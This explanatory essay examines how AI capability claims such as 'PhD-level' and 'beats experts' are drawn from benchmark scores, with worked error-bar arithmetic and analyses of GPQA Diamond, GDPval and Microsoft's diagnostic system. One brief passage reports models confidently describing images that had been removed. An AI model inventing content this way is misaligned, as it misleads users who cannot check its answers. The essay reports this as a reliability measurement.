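# Headline figures about AI capability: how they are made and how well they hold up

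## What a capability claim is made of

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers describe what their systems can do largely through test scores. A company's announcement of a new model (the trained program that produces the answers) usually lists the model's results on a handful of named tests. Companies and journalists then shorten those results into phrases such as "PhD-level" or "beats experts". Such a phrase is a headline claim, a short public statement about AI's abilities based on a test result.

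The test behind the claim is nearly always a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, an older and widely used benchmark, consists of grade-school math word problems. The model writes a short answer, which counts as right only if it matches the reference answer exactly. The reference answers make up the answer key, and the program, person or other model that checks responses against it is called the grader.

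Benchmarks become less informative over time because of contamination and saturation. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which can raise a score with no gain in ability. The science journalist Ananya reports in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* that OpenAI has acknowledged that parts of two benchmarks were in GPT-4's training data. Saturation occurs when top scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and set four aside as saturated, because the gap between the best model and the middling one was below 0.05 on a normalised scale.

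### The parts of a claim

Suppose a company announces that its model "beats experts" at biology, based on a benchmark of 200 questions. The model answered 160 correctly, while a panel of ten biologists averaged 150. The claim has five parts: the questions, the scoring rule, the test conditions, the people compared, and the words used to describe the result. Changing any of these can change the claim, even if the model stays the same.

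The result depends on which questions were chosen. If all 200 come from genetics, swapping half of them for ecology questions might widen the lead or reverse it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The AIME forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model handles larger numbers.

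The scoring rule matters just as much. On a test with four options per question, someone who knows 147 answers and guesses blindly at the other 53 will get about 160 right. Strict rules can push a score down. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a test in which the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the grader marked it a failure.

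Test conditions cover everything around the model while it works. They include the harness, which is the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory and sets its limits. As Anthropic points out, a test of an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, measures the model and the harness together. Test conditions also include the number of attempts. Pass@k is the share of questions that a model solves in at least one of k attempts, and pass@1 is accuracy with a single attempt. If an agent has a 75 percent chance of success on every task, then over three independent attempts it will succeed at least once on about 98 percent of tasks and all three times on about 42 percent. A company could accurately report any of these three figures for the same agent.

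The human baseline is the score that the people being compared with the AI get under stated conditions. "Biologists" might mean professors answering in their own specialty or graduate students answering outside it, with or without a search engine, in five minutes or an afternoon. A weak baseline makes the model look more capable than it is, while a model that scores below a panel of unusually strong specialists may still outdo most people in the profession.

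The wording is also part of a capability claim. The same result can be described as "answered more of 200 biology questions correctly than ten biologists did on average" or as "beats experts at biology". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ananya quotes, warns against moving from the first description to the second, because outscoring humans on a benchmark named after a general ability is different from outdoing them at that ability.

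### What 160 out of 200 supports

Some of the distance between those two sentences is a matter of arithmetic. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that its makers could have used. The score on the draw is then an estimate of the score on the pool. If the model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error of that estimate, its typical distance from the true value, is

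sqrt(p(1 − p)/n).

Here p is 0.8 and n is 200, so the standard error is sqrt(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95 percent range, about 5.5 points either way. The model's score on the whole pool could plausibly lie between 74.5 and 85.5 percent, a range that just includes the experts' average of 75 percent.

Even this range is slightly too narrow. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 100-question tests and found that ranges from this formula contained the true value 92.5 percent of the time instead of the intended 95. For small tests they recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here runs from 73.9 to 85.0 percent. At 200 questions the difference is small and does not change the conclusion.

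The experts' average is also uncertain. For simplicity, it can be treated as the score of one person with 150 right answers. If that person had answered a separate set of 200 questions, the model's 5-point lead would have a range of about 8 points either way. But both answered the same questions, and Miller recommends comparing results question by question in such cases. Questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other, so this shared difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. If the two sets of results correlate at 0.5, the range shrinks to 5.8 points either way and still includes zero. At 0.7, it shrinks to 4.5 points and excludes zero. A reader who has only the two totals can't work out the correlation, and so can't tell whether the range includes zero.

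All of this assumes that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. A reading test may ask a dozen questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage will miss several of them. When Miller allowed for this on the reading benchmark DROP, the standard error tripled. Larger tests narrow the range slowly, since halving it takes four times as many questions. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such calculations, warns that a 2-point gap between two models is often within the noise even on a few thousand questions.

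Whether the range matters depends on which accuracy one wants to know. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in February 2026, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The 5.5 points describe the uncertainty about the wider set. There is much less uncertainty about the 200 questions themselves, because the model answered 160 of them correctly and only variation between runs remains.

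So "beats experts" is true in the narrow sense that the model got more of these questions right, in this run, than these biologists did on average. It is reasonable to expect the model to lead again on 200 new questions, but the totals alone do not establish that it would. The result also does not mean that the model beats each of the experts. If five of the ten scored 180 and the other five 120, the average would still be 150, but half the panel would have done far better than the model. The test also provides no evidence about how well the model can design an experiment or notice that a sample has gone bad.

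Sceptics can also read too much into the range. A range that includes 75 percent does not show that the model is only as good as the experts, because it also includes 85 percent. The range accounts only for chance in which questions were selected. If the model lost ten correct answers because of a badly worded prompt or an overly strict grader, the range would not reflect that.

### Whether the test measures the ability

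More questions of the same kind would narrow the range, but they would not show that answering them amounts to being good at biology. That depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability people say it measures. Reasoning can't be measured directly, as height can with a tape measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) therefore treats such abilities as constructs, theoretical quantities that researchers have to infer from several imperfect indicators. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, gives lay readers the example of LinkedIn's puzzle games, which tell quick players that they are "smarter than 95% of CEOs". The times may be accurate, but they don't establish that the players are smarter.

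*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes one account in which validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. This suits headline claims, because the same score can be good evidence for a modest claim and poor evidence for a grand one. A high mark on multiple-choice medical questions shows that a model can answer such questions, but not that it has "doctor-level expertise" (an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's 2025 press release *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated*), since exams are a small part of what doctors do.

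The press release announced the review by Bean and colleagues, the broadest survey of how benchmark makers handle this problem. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers checked these by hand and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Each paper had one reviewer, who used a common codebook to record how the paper defined the ability, chose the tasks, scored the answers and justified its conclusions.

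Most papers, 78.2 percent, defined the ability they set out to measure. But the reviewers judged 47.8 percent of those definitions to be contested, so about four benchmarks in ten had a definition that most of the field would accept. Just over half of the papers offered any evidence for construct validity. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks, 32.4 percent compared models with a human baseline, and only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

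According to the Oxford Internet Institute, "around half" of the benchmarks in the review aimed to measure abstract ideas without clearly defining them. Readers could easily take this headline figure to mean that half the papers gave no definition, but only about a fifth gave none.

The percentages are also less exact than their decimals suggest. Two reviewers coded a sample of 46 papers separately, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it stops in 2024. Of the two main weaknesses it found, missing error ranges do less harm than vague definitions, because anyone who knows the number of questions can often work out a rough range afterwards, as above, but can't fix a vague definition that way.

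Desai and colleagues tested whether capability labels reflect what benchmarks measure. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks measure different things, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. For most capability labels, however, rankings agreed about as well across labels as within them. The scoring method often mattered more than the label, and benchmarks on which a language model graded free-form answers tended to resemble one another whatever their subject. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other tests of bias. One BBQ item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it through prejudice or poor reasoning.

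As Desai and colleagues acknowledge, differences in overall ability could explain part of this. If some models are better than others at nearly everything, all rankings will look alike, even on tests that measure separate abilities. The finding is therefore weak evidence that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a model, but a better reason to doubt that a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark shows much about reasoning in particular.

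### Who chooses the tests

Developers choose which results to publicise, and their choices differ. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogues every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 model releases in 2025 from 11 large American, European and Chinese developers. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2 percent appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5 percent in only a single release. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models.

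They also sorted the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, and compared this with how the announcements described them. The two often differed. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7 percent of the announcements that featured it presented it as a programming test. Others listed it under "reasoning", and xAI moved it from coding to "cost-efficient intelligence" between releases, although it still tested programming.

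Baack and colleagues conclude from this that highlighted benchmarks work as narrative devices, which developers use more to tell a story of progress and position a product than to allow comparison. They point to the growing share of benchmarks that come from industry and the popularity of tests whose makers present them as milestones toward artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people across most tasks).

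The counts support the claim about comparison better than the claim about motive. A developer might highlight a test that nobody else uses because it shows the model in a good light, because the older tests are saturated, or because the model does something new. A tally of announcements cannot distinguish between these reasons. The data cover a single year and exclude model cards, the more technical documents in which developers often report further results, so a benchmark missing from an announcement may well appear elsewhere. One person assigned the categories, though the co-authors reviewed them together.

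Despite this fragmentation, a few tests recur often. The 2025 edition of the AIME appeared in 46.8 percent of the announcements. Among Western developers, the most popular benchmark was GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions behind the phrase "PhD-level".

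## "PhD-level": the claim and the test behind it

OpenAI used the phrase "PhD-level" for this benchmark, GPQA, on September 12, 2024, when it announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. In the opening lines of *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), alongside o1's results in programming and mathematics contests, OpenAI wrote that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy on a benchmark of physics, biology, and chemistry problems". Further down, it explained that it had recruited experts with PhDs to answer the questions, and that o1 outscored them. It added that this did not make o1 "more capable than a PhD in all respects", only better at some problems that a person with a PhD should be able to solve.

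Digital Scholarship's *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview* quotes a companion post in which the company made a weaker comparison. The company wrote that its next model update performed "similarly to PhD students" on hard benchmark tasks in the same three subjects.

Eleven months later, the claim no longer had those limits. At the launch of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, likened GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student. He said GPT-5 was like "a legitimate Ph.D-level expert in anything", as Smith (2025) reported in *ChatGPT-5 underwhelming you?*. The written announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), was vaguer. In a passage about the model's tone, OpenAI wrote that using GPT-5 should feel like chatting with "a helpful friend with PhD‑level intelligence". The announcement also gave a new GPQA score of 88.4 percent for a version called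 GPT-5 pro.

Between the two launches, the claim changed from accuracy on a benchmark to expertise, and from three sciences to every subject. A higher GPQA score can't justify either change.

### What users found in GPT-5

Users began posting mistakes within hours. Keegan (2025), in *GPT-5*, reported that the model made a mistake about the spelling of "blueberry" and listed Indiana, Illinois and Texas among states with an R in their names. Quartz reported a wrong solution to the equation 5.9 = x + 5.11, a map that labelled Oklahoma "Gelahbrin", and a timeline of presidents that included "Willian H. Brusen". Futurism's *Lie With A Smile* described a user who had caught some false GDP figures only because they looked far too high, and who wondered how many other errors had gone unnoticed. Unnoticed errors are more serious than the spelling mistakes, because people tend to consult an expert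 on subjects where they can't check the answer themselves.

Some of these mistakes are poor evidence about what the model knew. *Chain of thought hallucination?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reported similarly garbled maps, but GPT-5 produced a perfect list when asked for the states, their capitals and their areas in text, so the trouble there was with drawing. People also post failures more readily than correct answers, and nobody knows how many ordinary questions GPT-5 got right for each failure posted.

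It is also unclear which model produced each answer. GPT-5 was a group of models behind a router, a program that sent easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model that reasons first. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* reported Altman's statement that the router had not been working for part of the day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI brought back its older models, promised more access to the reasoning mode and planned to show users which model was answering them. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI also doubled usage limits for Plus subscribers.

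A broken router is a fair explanation of why the product did worse than the benchmark, but the score and the promise were also about different systems. Altman had promised PhD-level intelligence even to free users, while the 88.4 percent came from GPT-5 pro, which only the most expensive individual plan included. OpenAI had run its tests at high reasoning effort, which it described as the upper bound of what a user might experience.

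OpenAI did publish figures on reliability, but they were relative. It reported that, with web search on, GPT-5's responses were about 45 percent less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's. In reasoning mode, they were about 80 percent less likely to contain one than responses from o3, its earlier reasoning model. If o3 made an error in a quarter of its responses, an 80 percent cut would leave errors in one response in 20. If o3 made an error in one response in 20, the cut would leave errors in one in 100. Comparing GPT-5 with human experts requires its actual error rate and the experts' error rate on the same questions.

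### How GPQA Diamond works

David Rein and seven colleagues released GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in November 2023. Specialists in physics, chemistry and biology wrote the questions, each with four possible answers, so blind guessing scores 25 percent on average. Other specialists in the same subject then tried to answer them. So did "non-experts", skilled people from other fields who could search the web freely. The questions are called "Google-proof" because the non-experts still got only 34 percent right after spending more than half an hour per question on average, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026).

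Vals AI, a company that tests models, includes sample questions on its results page, *GPQA Diamond* (2026). In one, a chemist leaving the lab complains that her compounds are "on top of each other", and the test-taker has to work out what she probably means. An organic chemist would recognise a remark about chromatography, a way of separating substances, and conclude that the compounds have similar polarities. A web search for the phrase would not help much.

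Another question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and asks which of four energy differences would let someone tell them apart clearly. By the uncertainty principle, the energy of a state that lasts 10⁻⁹ seconds is uncertain by roughly 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts. Only one of the options, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger than that. The solver has to know one principle and do one line of arithmetic. Like every question in the set, this one has a single correct answer that its writer already knew.

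The benchmark comes in three nested sets of 546, 448 and 198 questions, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language models. A question qualified for the smallest set, Diamond, if the two specialists who checked it agreed with the answer key and no more than one of three non-experts got it right. This rule favours questions that are hard for outsiders but have a clear answer.

### Whose 65, 70 and 81 percent?

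Several human scores circulate for this test, and writers often attach them to the wrong people or the wrong questions.

| Score | Who answered | Which questions |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | Skilled people from other fields, with web access | Wider GPQA set |
| 65% | Specialists with a PhD in the subject or working toward one | Wider GPQA set |
| 74% | The same specialists, leaving out mistakes that came to light afterwards | Wider GPQA set |
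| 69.7% | People with PhDs whom OpenAI recruited | Diamond |
| 81.3% | Specialists who checked the questions | Diamond |

The 65 percent figure dates from before the Diamond questions were selected. Yet both *USA* and *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from another testing company, Artificial Analysis, give 65 and 34 percent as the human scores on Diamond. The 34 percent for non-experts is impossible, because under the selection rule at most one in three of them answered each Diamond question correctly, so their average can't be higher than 33.3 percent.

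The 81.3 percent figure in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) is for Diamond, but the way Diamond's questions were selected raised it. Similarly, if a teacher kept only the exam questions that this year's class did well on and reported the class's average on those, the next class would probably score lower. Several descriptions of Diamond state that both specialists answered every question correctly, but then their score would be 100 percent. The actual rule must have been looser, presumably admitting questions where a specialist first answered wrong but later accepted the official answer.

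People who had no part in choosing the questions make a fairer comparison, and OpenAI's recruits come closest to that. Their score of 69.7 percent is sometimes credited to the wrong source. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for one of the UK AI Security Institute's tests, credits it to the benchmark's original paper. OpenAI's own paper *FrontierScience* does much the same, citing Rein and colleagues for an "expert baseline of 70%".

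The 69.7 percent figure comes from OpenAI. The o1 announcement describes the recruitment, and a *Nature* article, quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, attributes a score of just under 70 percent on Diamond to OpenAI's own scholars. The figures that others take from the original paper are 65, 74 and 81.3 percent. The arithmetic also fits, since 138 right answers out of 198 is 69.7 percent.

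OpenAI therefore supplied both sides of the comparison. Its announcement doesn't give the number of experts, the time they had or the tools they could use, which is little detail for a baseline that so many people now quote. The score is still plausible, because it falls between the specialists' 65 percent on the wider set and their inflated 81.3 percent on Diamond.

Whether o1 "exceeded" the experts also depended on the choice of baseline. It scored 77.3 percent, 7.6 points above OpenAI's recruits but 4 points below the 81.3 percent baseline. Even the lead over the recruits was uncertain, because by Miller's method it has a margin of error of almost 9 points either way if the two sets of answers are uncorrelated. A correlation of about 0.25 or more, which is quite possible, would make the margin smaller than the lead, but OpenAI published only totals, so the correlation can't be calculated.

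### Physics carried the score

OpenAI also broke the result down by subject. o1 got 92.8 percent in physics, 69.2 percent in biology and 64.7 percent in chemistry. These are very different results to put under one label, and the overall score depends on how many questions each subject contributes. According to *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Diamond has 86 questions in physics, 93 in chemistry and only 19 in biology. The weighted average is

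(86 × 92.8 + 93 × 64.7 + 19 × 69.2) / 198 = 77.3 percent,

which matches the published total. Now suppose that the benchmark's makers had ended up with 19 physics questions and 86 in biology. With the same score in each subject, o1's total would have been

(19 × 92.8 + 93 × 64.7 + 86 × 69.2) / 198 = 69.4 percent,

about level with the recruited experts. The model would have been exactly as good at each subject, but OpenAI would have had no lead to announce. Equal weights for the three subjects would have given 75.6 percent.

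The comparison assumes that the experts' average would have stayed at 69.7 percent, but they may also have been better at some subjects than at others, and OpenAI gave only their overall score. The biology score is also imprecise because it is based on only 19 questions. Each is worth more than 5 points, and the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 21 points either way. The calculation shows how much the total depends on the mix of subjects, but 69.4 percent is not a good estimate of what o1 would score on a biology-heavy test.

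Nearly all of o1's improvement over GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous main model, came from physics and chemistry. GPT-4o had scored 50.6 percent overall, and o1 scored 26.7 points higher. Physics contributed 14.5 of those points, chemistry 11.5 and biology 0.7, the equivalent of about one and a half more biology questions answered correctly.

Other reasoning models had the same weakness. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* reports that every model it covered scored more than 25 points higher in physics than in chemistry or biology. The suggested reason is that physics questions often break down into simple mathematical steps, which these models had learned to work through, while chemistry and biology questions depend more on specialised knowledge. On that evidence, describing o1 in 2024 as better than PhDs at physics questions would have been more accurate and more impressive.

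### Did developers inflate their scores?

Companies usually test their own models, so a reader might suspect that the scores themselves are too high. Epoch AI, a research organisation, checked this for GPQA Diamond by taking the best model it had evaluated from each of eight developers and comparing its own result with the published one. Seven of the published scores came from the developers. The eighth, for a Mistral model, came from an outside evaluator whose results Mistral had endorsed.

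The check divides the gap between the two scores by the standard error of Epoch AI's score. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7 percent and Epoch AI measured 84.5 with a standard error of 2.2, so the ratio is 1.2/2.2, or 0.55. A ratio of about 2 would count as a significant difference, and none of the eight came near that. Among the self-reported scores, the largest gap was for Llama 4 Maverick, where Meta reported 69.8 percent and Epoch AI measured 67, a ratio of 1.

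This check is better at ruling out large inflation than small. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, it would flag a company's score only if the company had overstated it by about 4 to 6 points or more. Six of the seven self-reported scores were slightly higher than Epoch AI's, and the average excess across all seven was 1.1 points. That excess could be due to chance or to developers choosing favourable settings. Either way, it is far too small to explain GPT-5's lead of about 15 points over the recruited experts.

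Epoch AI's eight models did not include o1, but others have tested it. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* puts it between 76 and 78 percent, in line with OpenAI's figure, and Vals AI measured 73.2. The lower result would have halved o1's lead over the experts. Still, OpenAI's number was broadly sound, and the exaggeration was in Altman's later wording.

### What "PhD-level" can mean in 2026

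Calling a model "PhD-level" may mean that it can answer exam questions that specialists with PhDs can answer, that it can do a researcher's work, or that it is as dependable as a specialist on any subject. The evidence is now much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The claim about exam questions holds, at least for the kind of science question in GPQA. When Vals AI updated its results on September 1, 2026, the top model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had answered 189 of 198 questions correctly (95.45 percent). Of the 138 entries on Vals AI's list, 96 had scored higher than the recruited experts, and 65 had scored above the inflated 81.3 percent. Vals AI no longer runs GPQA on new models because the test is saturated. Artificial Analysis lists a higher score, 96.3 percent, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

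At that level, the mix of subjects hardly matters for physics or chemistry. A model that scores 96.3 percent misses about seven questions, and even if all seven were in chemistry, it would still score 92 percent in that subject. Its biology score is less certain. If all seven were among the 19 biology questions, it would score only about 63 percent in biology, although that is unlikely.

The questions have been public since 2023, so contamination may have contributed to the rise. It is unlikely to be the main cause, because models also do well on newer questions. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) introduced 100 new short-answer problems written by medallists of international science olympiads. GPT-5.2, which had scored 92 percent on GPQA, got 77 percent on these, even though OpenAI had discarded some candidate problems because its own models could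 solve them.

"PhD-level" understates the breadth of these models, because a PhD covers one subject and GPQA covers physics, chemistry and biology. A physicist who scored 70 percent in physics and 34 percent in the other two subjects, as GPQA's non-experts did, would get about 50 percent on Diamond. GPT-4o had already reached that score in 2024. Models now outscore specialists in the specialists' own fields, and no single expert can match that across several fields.

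The result still depends on the settings. In December 2025, Inspect Evals recorded 65.2 percent for GPT-5.1, which finished the whole test in about two minutes. Vals AI measured 86.6 percent for the same model. The model probably scored lower in the quick run because it did much less reasoning. Someone who uses a chatbot in its fastest mode may likewise get answers below the experts' level.

#### Doing a researcher's work

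GPQA has no research tasks, and OpenAI's newer benchmark shows how much that can matter. Besides the olympiad problems, it has 60 research tasks written by scientists who have PhDs or are working toward one. Each task resembles part of a real project, such as working out how changing a molecule would affect its structure and reactivity. A model grades each response against a 10-point list of criteria, and a response needs at least 7 points to succeed. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 25 percent of the tasks.

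The gap between 92 and 25 percent shows that a high GPQA score was no guide to how well a model would handle these tasks. But the 25 percent score doesn't mean that AI could do a quarter of a scientist's job in December 2025. OpenAI had again discarded some tasks that its models could do, which lowers the score, and it reported no human score for comparison. A specialist outside her own narrow area might also have failed most of the tasks. OpenAI itself noted that they don't test whether a model can form new hypotheses or work with real experiments.

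Mathematics now offers stronger evidence. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Paul Erdős posed the conjecture in 1946, and it concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. No answer key existed, so the model could not have learned the solution from a leaked test. "PhD-level" is too modest a description of this kind of work, because a doctorate requires an original contribution to knowledge, but few theses settle a famous question that had been open for 80 years.

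A single success doesn't show how often such attempts fail, but a later release gives some idea. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The success rate of about 9 percent would be a very low exam score, but 372 results on research problems are more than a mathematician could expect to produce in a lifetime. Still, anyone who gave the model one particular problem would most likely have got no result.

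Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends open problems whose solutions a program can check as a successor to tests like GPQA. The claim about research is also strongest where results can be checked, as in mathematics, where other people or a computer can establish that a proof is right. Many other parts of a researcher's job have no such check, including choosing a question and judging whether a surprising measurement is real.

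Evidence on those parts is growing. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) found Claude Opus 5.5 more efficient than human experts at choosing experiments in AI research. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) compared AI with 60 doctoral students and 13 senior academics and found strengths on both sides. Only 6 of the 60 students were experts in the topic, so the study is better evidence of how AI compares with well-educated outsiders than with specialists.

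The claim that AI does a researcher's work therefore holds for proving theorems and for a growing number of separate research tasks. None of these results shows a model running a laboratory project from first idea to finished experiment.

#### Being dependable in everything

Altman's phrase "in anything" implies that a user can trust the model on any subject, which is the claim with the least support. Epoch AI's essay reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly missed a question from GSM8K, the grade-school benchmark, and that some models advised walking to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned. Epoch AI's staff also laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best models scored about 40 percent. In informal trials, people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour.

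The same author points out that people also get the GSM8K question wrong, that such slips are becoming harder to find, and that models may well catch them during a longer task. The slips are still a problem for the word "anything", because the person asking has no way to predict them. Someone who consults a chemist knows roughly which questions to take elsewhere, but a user can't tell from a model's ability to settle an open problem in geometry that it may go wrong on a furniture manual.

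Dependability also includes indicating when a question can't be answered. OpenAI tested this in 2025 by removing the images from a set of questions about charts, which made the questions impossible to answer. The older o3 confidently described the missing images 86.7 percent of the time, and GPT-5 still did so 9 percent of the time.

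## "Expert-level": comparing AI with human professionals

GPQA compares models with specialists on exam questions. Other studies compare them with professionals on samples of professional work, such as accounting tasks, diagnoses or research experiments. Phrases like "expert-level" or "outperforms professionals" leave out who the professionals were and how they worked.

### What a fair comparison needs

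The people in a human baseline should do the kind of work the test covers, at the level claimed. There should be enough of them that one brilliant or careless person doesn't decide the result. They also need realistic time and tools, and a reason to try. A professional paid a flat fee per case earns nothing more for spending an extra hour on a hard one, so a low score may reflect the pay more than the skill.

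Even then, "beats experts" can mean several things. Suppose three experts score 50, 60 and 70 percent on a test and a model scores 65. The model beats the experts' average of 60 but loses to the best of them. The experts could also pool their answers by majority vote. If their mistakes are independent, the share of questions on which at least two of them are right is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.65,

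exactly level with the model. At least one of them is right on 94 percent of questions, so a team that could always tell which member had the answer would leave the model far behind. Real experts tend to find the same questions hard, which makes pooling less powerful than this.

Panel size matters most for claims about the best expert. The top score among 20 people will usually be higher than the top score among three, partly through luck, even if the groups are equally skilled.

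Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified tasks from its own accounting benchmark (Barton, 2026, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*). Their accuracy averaged about 37 percent but ranged from zero to about 90 percent. A model that scored 60 percent would have been well above the group's average but well below its best accountant.

Claude Opus 5 removed the ambiguity by getting all 20 of its attempts right, each in under ten minutes. Most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours. The result is strong, but it covers only four well-defined tasks, and the accountants were junior staff. The web page's title, "Frontier Models Outscore CPAs" (the American term for licensed accountants), is broader than that.

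### GDPval: wins, ties and losses

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of comparison to 44 occupations, including lawyers, software developers, registered nurses and concierges. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the largest total pay among those that consist mainly of digital tasks.

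Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished product. In one example, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a list of steps and some screenshots into a formatted guide to the club's reservation procedure. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

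The published comparisons use 220 of these tasks, five per occupation. Another professional from the same occupation sees the request and ranks the unlabeled finished products. Each model did every task three times, and three people graded each attempt, which gives nine comparisons per task for each model.

The model can win, tie or lose each comparison, and OpenAI's headline figure adds the wins and ties. The table shows how that figure has risen. It also shows the share of comparisons in which the grader preferred the professional's work.

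| Model | Results published | Model wins or ties | Professional wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | 15.1% |

Many readers mistake the combined figure for wins alone. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* described the 47.6 percent as times when the AI "did better than an industry expert". The graders preferred the expert more often than they preferred Claude, however many ties there were. The paper's own terminology makes this mistake easier. Its appendix defines the win rate as how often graders rate the model's work better, but lists 39.0 percent for GPT-5, which is almost exactly its score for wins and ties together.

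Counting ties in the model's favor also raises the score that represents parity. If a model and a professional are evenly matched and t percent of comparisons are ties, each wins (100 − t)/2 percent, so the model's wins and ties total 50 + t/2 percent. With 20 percent ties, an evenly matched model would score 60 percent. Patwardhan and colleagues (2026) nonetheless draw the "parity line" at 50 percent on their conference poster.

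OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* stated that the model "outperforms industry professionals" at well-specified tasks, based on its 70.9 percent rate of wins or ties. That wording is probably right, but it depends on how many comparisons were ties. GPT-5.2 lost 29.1 percent of comparisons, so it won more than it lost unless ties made up over 41.8 percent of the total. For GPT-5.5, the same is true unless ties exceeded 69.8 percent. The table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) is labeled "wins or ties", but the main text reports only that the model "scores 84.9%". According to Epoch AI, the public GDPval leaderboard gives the win rate separately, so readers can check.

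Sampling error is too small to undermine the recent results. With 220 tasks, the margin of error is at most about 7 points either way for Claude Opus 4.1 and about 5 for GPT-5.5. The 2025 figures left doubt about which side was ahead, but the April 2026 figures are far above any plausible parity line and show GPT-5.5 ahead of individual, experienced professionals on tasks of this kind.

### Doctors without their usual aids

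Microsoft's comparison with doctors produced a much larger gap. Its software, MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has a language model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom proposes diagnoses while others challenge them or watch the cost. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

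Each case opens with a few sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI system then asks questions and orders tests, and a language model with access to the case file supplies the findings. Another language model marks the final diagnosis on a five-point scale, where 4 or more counts as correct. MAI-DxO's most accurate configuration got 85.5 percent of the cases right. The 21 doctors averaged 19.9 percent, and the best got 41 percent.

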